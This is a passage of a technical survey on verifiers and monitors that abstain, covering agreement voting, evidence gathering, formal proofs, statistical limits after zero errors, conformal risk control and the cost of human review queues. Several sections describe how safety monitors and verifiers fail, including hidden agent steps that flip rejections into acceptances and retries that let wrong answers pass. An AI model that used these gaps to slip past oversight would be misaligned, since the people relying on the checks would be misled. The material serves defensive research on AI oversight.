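In *VERDICT*, Guan, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns drawings of molecules in chemistry papers into machine-readable structures. Four recognition programs read each drawing. Different strings of text can describe the same molecule, so the system converts each reading into a standard identifier. It then counts how many programs produced the most common identifier and accepts that reading if the count is high enough. The researchers tested the system on 263 drawings from chemistry journals.

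| Programs that must agree | Coverage | Readings accepted | Wrong readings accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 263 | 67 | 25.5% |
| 2 | 81.7% | 215 | 24 | 11.2% |
| 3 | 52.1% | 137 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 59 | 1 | 1.7% |

Raising the requirement from two programs to three removed 78 readings, 22 of which were wrong. Raising it to four removed another 78, only one of which was wrong.

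Unanimity has such low coverage partly because one program, DECIMER, is weak. It read only 37.6% of these drawings correctly, so all four programs could agree on the right answer for at most that share. When Guan and colleagues added a fifth program and required any four to agree, coverage was 42.2% and the error rate was 0.9%.

The system did reach zero errors on another dataset, 494 drawings from US patents. It required all four programs to agree and accepted 43.1% of the drawings. When only three had to agree, it accepted 76.3% and made about four errors. Avoiding those errors therefore took about 164 more abstentions. On a second set of patent drawings, requiring all four to agree still left an error rate of 2.1%.

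Agreement predicted correctness much better than the alternatives did. Given a random correct reading and a random wrong one, the correct one had more votes about 92% of the time, counting ties as half. The confidence score of MolScribe, the most accurate of the four programs, ranked the correct reading higher only 67% of the time. Redrawing the molecule and comparing the picture with the original did so 55% of the time, little better than chance.

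Programs can also agree on a wrong answer. Guan and colleagues ran the system on figures from about 1,900 open-access articles. When they loosened the rule for matching two readings, the number of accepted readings rose from 6,881 to 9,074. All 2,193 new readings were fragments or contained placeholders, rather than being complete molecules, and exactly two programs had agreed on each. A filter added after someone noticed this pattern now removes such readings. A chemist later checked 400 of the released readings. Among those the chemist could score, 1 of 199 was wrong where at least three programs had agreed, and 8 of 191 were wrong where only two had.

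*MAVERICK* (Dong, Yao and Dong, 2026) reports zero false accepts with far less abstention. The system checks whether references written by a language model are real. Three AI agents assess each reference using different sources of evidence, thresholds and criteria. The system releases a reference automatically only if all three accept it, and ambiguous cases go to a person. In a test on 5,094 references, it gave a clear verdict on 93.4% and accepted none of the 1,280 fabricated ones. In smaller trials on legal citations and clinical trial records, totalling 400 cases, none of its automatic verdicts was wrong.

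The argument for the method is that if each agent accepts a fabricated reference with probability *p*, and the agents' errors are independent, then all *k* agents accept it with probability *p*^*k*. For three agents, Dong and colleagues put this at no more than 0.0024%, which corresponds to a *p* of about 2.9%. The result depends heavily on independence. If one agent accepting a fabricated reference made each of the others five times as likely to accept it, the joint rate would be 25 times higher, at 0.06%, and a test on 1,280 fabricated references would still produce no false accepts almost half the time. The test is therefore too small to confirm independence, and on its own it rules out only rates above roughly 0.23%.

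The chemistry results give a direct check on whether errors are independent in another task. The four programs were right on 37.6%, 61.6%, 64.3% and 70.7% of the drawings. All four were right on 22.1%, compared with about 10.5% (the product of the four rates) if their errors were independent. Some drawings are easy for every program and others are hard for most of them, although the programs differ in design and training data.

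Shared errors are more serious when the question is yes-or-no. If two judges are both wrong about whether a reference is real, they will always agree, so comparing their answers won't reveal the error. When two programs both misread a molecule, they usually produce different wrong molecules, and the disagreement reveals the problem.

*HALLMARK* describes a checker for the same task as MAVERICK. The checker accepted a citation only if three databases of academic papers, CrossRef, OpenAlex and arXiv, all held a paper with a matching title. It still accepted 16.5% of the bad citations, and it rejected 72.9% of the valid ones. Many bad citations combine a real title with the wrong authors or venue, so the title matches in every database that holds the paper. MAVERICK's three agents use different criteria to avoid this kind of shared error. Whether they succeed depends on how often all three wrongly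 accept the same fabricated reference.

### Abstaining when evidence is missing

A verifier can also look for more evidence before it decides. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an AI agent has completed a task on a phone or computer. The verifier first finds out which apps, files and databases the device contains. It then lists requirements, for example that exactly one new video exists, and checks each one by taking screenshots, reading files or querying an app's database. It may use the agent's claim to have finished as a hint about where to look, but not as evidence.

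The verifier needs only one confirmation from stored data to conclude that the agent met a requirement, but two separate checks to conclude that the agent did not. If it has neither, the requirement remains unknown. The verifier accepts the task if it has confirmed every essential requirement, rejects it if it has refuted any of them, and otherwise abstains.

Sun and colleagues tested two versions on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks. One version had access to only the screen, and the other could also read files and databases.

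| Evidence available | Coverage | Accuracy on decided tasks | Failed tasks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 45% | 87.9% | 3 of 41 |
| Screen, files and databases | 82% | 95.1% | 3 of 41 |

Giving the verifier access to stored data nearly doubled its coverage without adding any false accepts. Much of the first version's abstention was therefore avoidable, and the right way to avoid it was to give the verifier more information rather than change its confidence threshold.

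The 95.1% accuracy on decided attempts overstates the verifier's safety. The published percentages fit a test of 74 attempts, although Sun and colleagues list 116 for AndroidWorld. Assuming 74 attempts, the better version decided 61 and got three wrong, all of them false accepts. It accepted 32, so its acceptance risk, the share of accepts that were wrong, was 9.4%, about twice its error rate on decided attempts.

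On desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, the verifier decided 78% of attempts with 88.7% accuracy. On tasks in scientific software, it decided 70% with 91.6% accuracy. According to Sun and colleagues, about 18 of its 28 false accepts on OSWorld were attempts that the benchmark's checker had wrongly marked as failures. Even a perfect verifier would appear to make false accepts when the reference labels contain mistakes like these.

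If the verifier has only a recording of the agent's work, it cannot collect evidence that the recording omits. On recordings of web tasks, the verifier could settle 33% of cases from screenshots alone and 75% when the recordings also included a structured description of each page.

The citation checkers in *HALLMARK* show that one must ask which error an abstention avoids. The benchmark's "false-positive rate" is the share of valid citations that a checker wrongly flags, which is a rate of false rejections. As mentioned earlier, abstaining barely changes this rate for bibtex-updater, the checker that searches databases. Its effect on false accepts is much larger. The published rates imply these counts for 1,119 citations:

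| Verdict | Valid citations | Bad citations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 438 | 4 |
| Rejects | 26 | 497 |
| Abstains | 49 | 105 |

The checker makes only four false accepts if a person reviews the citations it leaves undecided. If those citations count as valid, as they do in the benchmark's main results, there are 109 false accepts, or 18% of all the bad citations. There are 26 false rejections either way. Bad citations make up 68% of the undecided ones, compared with 54% of all citations, so the checker abstains more often on bad citations than on valid ones. These figures are probably optimistic, because the same researchers developed the checker and the benchmark together.

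A second search can settle some of the cases the first could not. In a two-stage version, bibtex-updater passed 237 citations to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could run its own searches and left 84 undecided. The combined system decided 92.5% of all citations. Among those, it accepted 1.1% of the bad ones and rejected 3.7% of the valid ones.

Abstention worked less well for language models that relied on memory. Many treated recent papers as fake because the papers appeared after the models' training data ended. The researchers added an instruction to answer "uncertain" if the paper might be too recent or the model could not confidently recall it. They then tested four models on 448 citations with recent dates and 150 older ones.

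| Model | Valid recent papers rejected, original prompt | Valid recent papers rejected, new prompt | "Uncertain" on recent citations, new prompt | "Uncertain" on older citations, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% | 0% | 94.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% | 0% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% | 47.0% | 19.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% | 9.7% | 48.9% | 8.7% |

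The rejection rates exclude uncertain answers. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B both reached zero false rejections, but Qwen3-235B gave a verdict on only about one of the 448 recent citations. It also abstained on nearly all the older ones, so its abstentions did not depend on whether it could recognize the paper. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still made errors, but it abstained far more often on recent papers than on older ones, which was the purpose of the instruction.

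### Accepting only with a proof

A verifier is sound if it makes no false accepts, meaning that everything it accepts is safe. It is complete if it can accept everything that is safe. A sound but incomplete verifier rejects some safe cases or leaves them undecided.

Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A verifier that always finishes and never makes a mistake must therefore abstain on some programs. This limit may not apply to a more restricted problem.

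*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) tests a verifier on 832 sets of rules for medical software. Each set has a safety property, such as that the software never recommends two drugs that are dangerous together. The verifier translates the rules into logical constraints, adds the statement that the property fails, and uses a program called a solver to search for an input that satisfies all of them. If no such input exists, the property holds for every input. If the solver finds one, the verifier runs the rules on it to confirm the violation. If the solver returns "unknown", for instance because it has run out of time, the verifier abstains.

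The verifier never abstained in this test. It found all 612 violations, raised no false alarms on the 220 safe rule sets, and took about 3 milliseconds per set. The sets were small enough for the researchers to determine the correct answers separately, by trying every input or following every reachable state. Deciding every case without error is much easier on problems of this size.

Testing each rule set on 1,000 random inputs or sequences of events missed 43 of the 612 violations. A leading language model found all of them without a false alarm, matching the solver's score. But the model's score describes only these 832 rule sets, whereas each of the solver's proofs covers every input to its rule set.

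Proofs about neural networks are much harder to obtain. For a common type of network, deciding whether any input can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. An exact verifier may therefore reach its time limit without an answer. A faster verifier can compute a range that is sure to contain every possible output. If the range contains no forbidden output, the network is safe. If it does contain one, the network may never produce it, so the verifier can return only "unknown". *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* notes that exact verification does not yet scale to the largest models.

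The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, uses ranges in this way to verify eBPF programs, which are small programs that users load into the kernel to monitor or control a computer. A faulty program could crash the whole machine, so the kernel's verifier examines each one before it runs. It follows every path that it cannot rule out, tracks the values that each variable might have, and accepts the program only if every path is safe. It also refuses any program that exceeds a limit on how many instructions it will examine, so it treats undecided programs as unsafe.

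*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a fault that made the verifier reject safe programs. The verifier represents each value with four ranges and one bit pattern. Suppose the range for a variable is 0 to 15, but the bit pattern shows that it must be exactly 15. An instruction that runs only if the variable is 10 or less can then never run. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it narrowed the range to between 0 and 10, which contradicted the bit pattern. When it later detected the contradiction, it treated the variable as if it could have any value and continued. It could then reject the program because of code that would never run.

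Such faults persisted for more than three years. In one case, the verifier rejected valid networking programs after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster of computers lost its connections. Zero false accepts did not prevent this outage, because the verifier caused it by rejecting programs the cluster needed.

Earlier researchers had proved these parts of the verifier sound, but their proofs did not rule out the fault. The proofs required the verifier to keep every value that a variable could have. On a path that can never run, a variable has no possible values, so the verifier meets the requirement whatever it does. Vishwanathan and colleagues added a fast check for contradictions between the five descriptions, so that the verifier can drop impossible paths at once. The check increased the verifier's running time by 1.48% on average.

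A proof is also only as good as the property it proves. In the medical study, the researchers encoded a guideline for young infants with a fever, saying that a baby with certain warning signs should not go home. They then left one sign, a high count of a type of white blood cell, out of the discharge rule. Because the safety property still included that sign, the solver found a 22-day-old baby whom the faulty rule would send home. If the property had left it out too, the solver would have proved the faulty rule safe.

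Software can also introduce errors when it translates the rules into constraints. The researchers checked their translation against the separately established answers for all 832 sets, a check that is practical only for small problems.

### Comparing error and coverage

The values in the table are selective risks unless labeled otherwise. VERDICT either accepts a reading or abstains, so its selective risk and acceptance risk are the same.

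| Method | Verifier and task | Error | Coverage | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | SIFT, faithfulness of reasoning | 0% | 5% | 14,996 traces from 750 problems, a quarter of them for testing |
| Confidence threshold | SIFT, faithfulness of reasoning | 20.3% | 45% | Same |
| Confidence threshold | CorrectGuard, best model for each guard | 10% | 24–36% | About 46,500 inputs |
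| Confidence threshold | CorrectGuard, privacy-preserving version | 10% | 14.4% for one guard, under 2% for two | Same |
| Confidence threshold | Qwen2.5-32B in Safety-Flag, harmful content | 4.4% | 50% | About 1,400 items |
| Agreement | VERDICT, three of four programs, journal drawings | 1.5% | 52.1% | 263 drawings |
| Agreement | VERDICT, all four programs, US patent drawings | 0% | 43.1% | 494 drawings |
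| Agreement | MAVERICK, references | 0 of 1,280 fabricated references accepted | 93.4% | 5,094 references |
| Evidence | VeriCUA, phone tasks | 4.9%; 3 of 41 failed tasks accepted | 82% | 74 attempts |
| Evidence | bibtex-updater in HALLMARK, citations | 3.1%; 4 bad citations accepted | 86% | 1,119 citations |
| Evidence | GPT-5.1 in HALLMARK, told to answer "uncertain" | No false rejections | 5.6% | 448 citations |
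| Proof | Solver, medical rules | 0% | 100% | 832 rule sets |

Two of the verifiers that reached zero error left few or no cases undecided. The solver worked on small, exactly defined problems, and MAVERICK worked on a question that a search can often settle.

SIFT and VERDICT abstained much more than their accuracy required. SIFT's score was too weak to separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones. On the patent drawings, VERDICT left 281 readings undecided when all four programs had to agree, although the most common reading was correct for about 239 of them. A vote among four programs can sort readings into only four groups, so VERDICT could not pick out those 239.

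With its original prompt, GPT-5.1 had rejected three quarters of the valid recent papers, so abstaining on recent citations was reasonable. It also abstained on half of the older ones, which was much less justified.

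## What does a test with no false accepts prove?

A test with no false accepts can show that a verifier's false-accept rate is probably below some limit, but not that the rate is zero. The limit depends on how many relevant cases the test contained.

### The limit after zero errors

Suppose that a verifier errs on each case with probability *p*, and that its errors are independent. The chance of a clean test on *n* cases is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual 95% standard, a clean test rules out every value of *p* that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so

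upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Cases without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,500 | 0.20% |
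| 30,000 | 0.01% |

### Counting the right cases

*n* must be the number of cases in which the error could have occurred. These are the accepted cases for the acceptance risk and the unsafe cases for the false acceptance rate.

In the running example, verifier B accepted 1,500 actions and none was unsafe, so its acceptance risk could be as high as 0.20%. Verifier A's observed acceptance risk was 0.21%, so the test gives only weak evidence that an action is safer when B accepts it than when A does. The test gives stronger evidence that B accepts a smaller share of unsafe actions, because accepting none of the 200 unsafe actions limits its false acceptance rate to 1.5%, far below the 10% observed for A.

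A verifier that abstained on everything would get the same 1.5% limit, because it too would accept none of the 200 unsafe actions. Its acceptance risk would remain unknown, because with no accepted cases *n* is zero and the limit on that risk is 100%.

Using all 10,000 actions as *n* would be a mistake. The resulting limit of 0.03% would apply to the share of all actions that are false accepts, and B could reduce that share just by abstaining more.

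Establishing a low error rate takes a very large test. To show that its acceptance risk is below 0.01%, B would need about 30,000 accepted cases without an error. Since B accepts 15% of cases, the test set would need about 200,000 cases. A developer could label only the cases B accepts, but B would still have to judge all 200,000. Showing that the false acceptance rate is below 0.01% would take 30,000 unsafe cases. If 2% of actions are unsafe, a developer would have to collect 1.5 million ordinary actions to find that many.

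The cases must also be independent. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports that an automated evaluator wrongly admitted none of 20 components in a control group. That gives a limit of 13.9%. Counting each component separately under each set of test conditions raises *n* to 54 and lowers the limit to 5.4%, but results for the same component are likely to be related. The paper bases its conclusion on the 20 components and presents the count of 54 only as a description.

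*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found similar problems in zero and near-zero results that AI developers had published. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither number can be used as a count of independent cases. A 0% reported without the number of cases is even harder to interpret, because it may be a small rate rounded down.

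### How much a clean test should change one's mind

Kaur calculates how far a clean test shifts the odds that a system has a given harm rate rather than half that rate. AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on all 520 prompts reduces the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds fall by only 23%. By the same formula, B's 1,500 clean accepts would reduce the odds that its acceptance risk is 0.01% rather than 0.005% by about 7%.

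A deliberate search for failures can provide more evidence than a large random test. In Kaur's invented example, an attack works 90% of the time on a high-risk system and 10% of the time on a low-risk one, so one failed attack reduces the odds of high risk ninefold. If the two systems failed on 0.1% and 0.05% of random prompts, a random test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to do the same. The attack's success rate on low-risk systems matters as much as its rate on high-risk ones, because an attack that worked 90% of the time on both would provide no evidence when it failed.

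### Choosing the threshold on the test data

The rule of three assumes that the developer fixed the verifier and its threshold before seeing the test results. If the developer looks at the results and then puts the threshold just above the highest-scoring error, the verifier will have no errors above the threshold on that test. Almost any verifier can achieve this, because only its most confident verdict has to be right.

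Trying many versions has a similar effect. Suppose twenty versions of a verifier each have an acceptance risk of 0.2%, and each goes through a separate test with 1,500 accepted cases. Any one version has about a 5% chance of a clean test, but the chance that at least one does is 64%. The effect is smaller for different thresholds on the same score, because they accept many of the same cases. It also depends on the number of available thresholds. VERDICT's vote count allowed only four, but a continuous score can allow thousands.

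The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one dataset and test it on another. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a procedure that uses one dataset for both and corrects for the choice:

1. The user sets a target error rate and a failure probability δ, and collects *m* labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. The procedure ranks the cases by confidence and puts the threshold in the middle.
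3. It counts the errors above the threshold and calculates an exact upper limit on the error rate. If there are no errors, this is the formula above with δ/*k* in place of 0.05, where *k* is the number of thresholds it will try.
4. If the limit is below the target, it lowers the threshold to decide more cases. Otherwise it raises the threshold. It repeats this *k* times, halving the search range each time, so *k* is log₂ *m* rounded up.

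The procedure controls selective risk, but applying it only to accept verdicts would control acceptance risk instead. With 10,000 cases, *k* is 14, and the limit on B's acceptance risk rises from 0.20% to 0.37%. Showing a risk below 0.01% would take about 59,000 accepts, none of them false, from nearly 400,000 cases.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on a neural network that classified 93.5% of images in the CIFAR-10 dataset correctly. They used about 5,000 images to choose each threshold and set δ to 0.001. With a target error rate of 1%, the network decided 78.6% of a separate set of images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it decided 96.0% and got 4.9% wrong. Even if the network had classified all 5,000 images correctly, the procedure could not have guaranteed an error rate below 0.19%, so a target of zero would have been impossible.

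The correction divides δ by the number of thresholds tried, even though the results at one threshold determine which one is tried next. A stricter correction would count every threshold that the search could have reached.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing the order in advance. Its procedure starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure. It can approve a threshold that is too risky only if it wrongly passes the first such threshold in the order. The chance of that is at most δ, so no further correction is necessary. However, the first threshold must accept enough cases to have any chance of passing. For a 1% target at 95% confidence, the rule of three requires at least 299 accepted cases, all correct.

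### Certifying risk and coverage together

A limit on risk alone does not prevent a verifier from abstaining on nearly everything. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, add a minimum share of cases that the system must accept. Their method requires three separate datasets. The developer trains the system on one and uses another to draw up a list of candidate settings, a maximum risk and a minimum acceptance rate. The method uses the last dataset only once, to calculate three quantities for each setting:

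- an upper limit that shows whether the risk among accepted cases is below the maximum
- a lower limit on the acceptance rate
- a lower limit on utility, meaning the value of the accepted cases minus the cost of abstentions.

It discards any setting that fails either of the first two requirements and returns the remaining setting with the highest guaranteed utility. If none remains, it returns "INFEASIBLE". The limits are wide enough to hold for every setting at once, so choosing the best one afterwards does not invalidate them.

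The method needs more data when the minimum acceptance rate is lower, so a system that accepts very little is harder to certify. With 35 candidate settings and 95% confidence, the method requires about 3,200 cases for a minimum of 10% and about 32,000 for a minimum of 1%.

Yu and Liu tried the method on a network that labels every pixel in an image. They required that accepted images have at most 10% of their pixels wrong on average, and that the network accept at least 10% of images. They repeated the test on 30 random splits of the data, using 4,000 images to certify each. The method returned a usable setting in 29 of them, with a median acceptance rate of 22%. An older method could not certify any setting.

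The method is less suited to showing that errors are extremely rare. With 10,000 cases, 35 settings and no false accepts by B, the lowest acceptance risk its formula can certify is about 1.9%. The bound is this high partly because the method allows for errors of varying size, such as the share of wrong pixels, and partly because it guarantees several things at once.

### Checking until a score passes

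Repeated checks also make false accepts more likely while a verifier is in use. Many AI systems revise an answer until the verifier gives it a high enough score. If a wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing each time, the chance that one passes within ten attempts is about 40%.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, propose a rule that accounts for these repeated looks. Before use, the developer collects wrong answers and keeps those to which the verifier gave the highest scores. Each new answer then gets a value

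*p* = (1 + number of these failures that scored at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of failures)

A small *p* means that few known failures scored this well. The rule measures evidence with a running product that starts at 1. Each *p* multiplies it by a factor that is above 1 when *p* is small and below 1 when *p* is large. The system releases the answer if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false release. If this hasn't happened after a fixed number of attempts, it abstains.

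The rule works like a series of fair bets. On a task the system cannot solve, the total should not grow on average. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. So if α is 10%, the chance of a false release on such a task is at most 10%.

In the experiment, a small coding model made ten attempts at each programming task. The verifier scored each attempt on 30 tests, and Cho and Sun used 70 hidden tests to determine whether the attempt was correct. On 30 of the tasks, none of the ten attempts was correct.

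| Release rule | Unsolved tasks with a false release | Solved tasks with a release | Wrong answers among releases on solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is confident | 23 of 30 | 78.4% | 12.1% |
| Score is high and stable | 7 of 30 | 93.2% | 2.9% |
| One *p* of 0.20 or less | 2 of 30 | 99.3% | 2.7% |
| One *p* of 0.10 or less | 0 of 30 | 0% | No releases |
| Accumulated evidence, α = 10% | 0 of 30 | 77.0% | 0% |
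| Accumulated evidence, α = 5% | 0 of 30 | 74.3% | 0.9% |

No single score could reach a *p* of 0.10. Because 24 of the 170 known failures had perfect scores, even a perfect score gave a *p* of 25/171, or 0.146. Each perfect score multiplied the evidence by about 1.56, so the system could still release an answer after several of them.

Zero false releases in 30 is weak evidence on its own. By the rule of three, the true rate of false releases could be up to 9.5%, so the test barely supports the 10% guarantee and is too small to support the 5% one. The guarantee also covers only tasks the system cannot solve. On a solvable task, the system may still release a wrong answer before it finds the right one.

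The guarantee also assumes that, on tasks the system cannot solve, high scores are no more likely at any step than they are among the known failures, whatever the previous scores were. This assumption may fail in practice, because a model that repeats the same mistake gets the same score each time. In one of Cho and Sun's examples, wrong answers scored 0.967 on all ten attempts. The evidence rose to 5.5, short of the 10 needed to release an answer, so the system abstained. At the same rate of growth, the system would have released a wrong answer on the fourteenth attempt.

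### Limiting missed detections

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that scores a language model's output as the model produces it. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold, and the alarm can stop the output or send it to a stronger verifier or a person. A missed detection is an unsafe output that never causes an alarm, so it is a false accept.

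They set the threshold by conformal risk control, a method that uses labelled examples to keep the average error rate on new cases below a target ε. To limit missed detections, it takes *n*₀ unsafe examples and chooses the lowest threshold for which

(number missed + 1) ÷ (*n*₀ + 1) ≤ ε

The added 1 allows for a miss on the next unsafe case. If the monitor misses none of 200 unsafe examples, the formula supports a target of 0.5%. This is lower than the 1.5% from the rule of three because the guarantee is weaker. It limits the average missed detection rate over all the sets of examples the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set could still give a threshold that misses more. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. At 95%, the target is again about 1.5%.

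Their main experiments limit false alarms instead. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary that calls the system CRC Monitor, gives approximate results for a false alarm limit of 20%. The monitor detected 99.5% of harmful outputs in one dataset. In another, it stayed within the false alarm limit but detected only 32% of harmful conversations.

Schirmer and colleagues set limits on how often a monitor could miss detections on mathematics problems. The monitor stayed within these limits, but strict limits caused many false alarms. False alarms were more common for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for Mistral-7B, which solved 26%.

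### When the inputs change

Most of these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the test cases. Cho and Sun's rule can tolerate some differences, but their effect grows with each look. If each score can at most double the evidence, and the probabilities of different values of *p* are off by up to five percentage points at each look, the 10% limit on false releases rises to 26% after ten looks.

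VERDICT's results suggest that a limit can easily fail on new data. Its rule made no errors on about 213 accepted US patent drawings, which gives an upper limit of 1.4% on the error rate, but the same rule had an error rate of 2.1% on the second set.

A verifier can also receive different records of the same agent behavior. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) took about 2,200 test cases built from existing records of agents' work and hid part of each record in three ways. They replaced several steps with a single summary action, presented some steps as the work of another agent whose actions were not visible, or removed the details of earlier steps. Seven language models judged the full and shortened records under four sets of instructions.

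| Verifier's instructions | Coverage with full records | Coverage with shortened records | Unsafe or failed cases first rejected, then accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict directly | 98.4% | 98.7% | 41.3% |
| Abstain if the evidence is insufficient | 97.0% | 80.4% | 29.4% |
| Request the hidden steps if necessary | 97.1% | 93.3% | 26.2% |
| Review the evidence a second time, and abstain if it is insufficient | 94.6% | 67.3% | 24.8% |

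The last column comes from two of the four benchmarks and covers only cases that the verifier correctly rejected when it saw the full record. Verifiers that reviewed the evidence twice abstained on about a third of the shortened records but still accepted a quarter of the bad cases they had caught before. If a verifier correctly rejected all 200 unsafe cases in a test with full records, its false acceptance rate would have an upper limit of 1.5%. At the rate in the table, it would accept about 50 of the same 200 cases once the records were shortened.

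The second review also made the verdicts worse overall. It corrected 8.7% of first judgments that were wrong or missing, but spoiled 28.5% of those that were right. Verifiers that could request the hidden steps accepted almost as few bad cases and kept much higher coverage, although they rejected more good cases.

Restoring the hidden steps corrected 85.5% of the judgments that had failed on shortened records. In a smaller experiment with two models and two benchmarks, restoring the steps corrected 74% to 83% of failures, while asking again with the same shortened record corrected 23% to 33%.

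## What does it cost to review the cases a verifier leaves undecided?

A verifier that makes almost no errors may still be expensive, because someone has to judge the cases it leaves undecided. The simplest estimate of the expected cost per case is

coverage × selective risk × cost of an error + abstention rate × cost of a review

Coverage times selective risk is the share of all cases that the verifier gets wrong. In the running example, verifier A makes 340 errors and needs no reviews, while B makes 40 errors and needs 8,400 reviews. If we count one error as equal to *e* reviews, A's total is 340*e* reviews and B's is 40*e* + 8,400. B's total is lower only if *e* is above 28, which is 56 minutes of a reviewer's time at two minutes per review.

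This calculation treats wrong rejections and false accepts as equally bad. Suppose instead that a wrong rejection takes as much work as one review, because a person has to sort it out. A then takes the work of 320 reviews, plus the harm from 20 false accepts, and B takes the work of 8,440 reviews. B is better only if a false accept is worse than 406 reviews, or about 13.5 hours of work. Deleting a colleague's branch could be that bad, but many smaller mistakes would not be.

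By Chow's rule, a case is worth reviewing if the chance of an error exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, applied this kind of formula to content moderation. A language model decides whether a text breaks a policy. A second, much simpler model estimates how likely that decision is to be right, using the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence and whether it labelled the evidence or the policy inconclusive. If the estimate is too low, the decision goes to a person. They set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of a missed error, which they estimated from the customers a business would lose.

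The table shows the published results for GPT-4o-mini, an older model, on about 900 decisions, 150 of them wrong. The published costs imply the number of errors caught.

| Rule | Decisions sent to people | Errors caught | Published cost | Cost of reviews and missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every decision | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Escalate if the model's answer has a low probability | 339 (38%) | About 102 | $138 | About $224 |
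| Escalate if the second model predicts an error | 148 (16%) | About 100 | $38 | About $122 |

The last two columns differ because the published formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. It subtracts the cost of the error, even though the error is already excluded from the count of missed errors. When the saving is counted once, the second model saves less than 4%, rather than 70%, compared with trusting every decision.

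The second model is still much better than the simple threshold, since it catches about as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. At these prices, reviewing saves money only if more than 64% of the escalated decisions are wrong. The share was 68% with the second model and 30% with the simple threshold, so only the second model saves money. If an error cost as much as ten reviews, both would. Trusting every decision would then cost as much as 1,500 reviews, compared with 819 for the simple threshold and 648 for the second model.

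The formula assumes that a reviewer is always right and immediately available. Real reviewers miss some unsafe cases, and those errors add to the total cost. They also have limited time, so cases may have to wait.

### How long cases wait

Suppose the 10,000 actions in the running example arrive every day. Reviewing B's 8,400 undecided cases at two minutes each would take 280 hours a day, or 40 people reviewing for seven hours each.

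Exactly 40 reviewers would not be enough. They could keep up only by working every minute, but cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. Time lost when there are too few cases to review can't be recovered, so the backlog from busy periods tends to grow. With 42 reviewers, each would be busy about 95% of the time, which leaves a little time to catch up.

The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random and review times that vary at random. Let *r* be the share of time that the reviewer is busy. Cases arrive *r* times as fast as a busy reviewer finishes them. In the long run, the number of cases present rises from *n* to *n* + 1 as often as it falls back, so having *n* + 1 cases is *r* times as likely as having *n*. The average number of cases present is then *r*/(1 − *r*). A new case waits for all of them, so this is also the average wait, in multiples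 of the average review time.

| Share of time busy | Average wait in reviews | Average wait at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 3.3 hours |

The wait grows so quickly because 1 − *r* is the fraction of time left to clear a backlog. Going from 95% to 99% busy adds little to the work completed but cuts that spare time from 5% to 1%.

Cases wait much less if the reviewers share one queue. If each of the 42 reviewers had a separate list, the average wait would be 20 reviews, or 40 minutes. If the next free reviewer always took the next case, the average wait would be about 40 seconds, according to the standard formula for a shared queue. A large team can therefore work close to its limit without long delays, but a small increase in work can overload it. If B's abstention rate rose from 84% to just over 88%, or the average review took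 six seconds longer, all 42 reviewers would be fully occupied and the backlog would grow again.

### Why a fixed price per review gives the wrong policy

Chow's rule charges the same penalty for every abstention. When staff are limited, however, each new review also delays the cases behind it, so its true cost depends on how many are waiting. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, call this extra cost the "shadow price" of capacity. Their rule sends a case to a person if

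expected cost of an automatic decision ≥ fee for a review + extra future cost of one more case in the queue

The last term rises with the backlog. As the queue gets longer, people should review only the riskier cases, and the software should decide some cases that it would have escalated if the queue were shorter.

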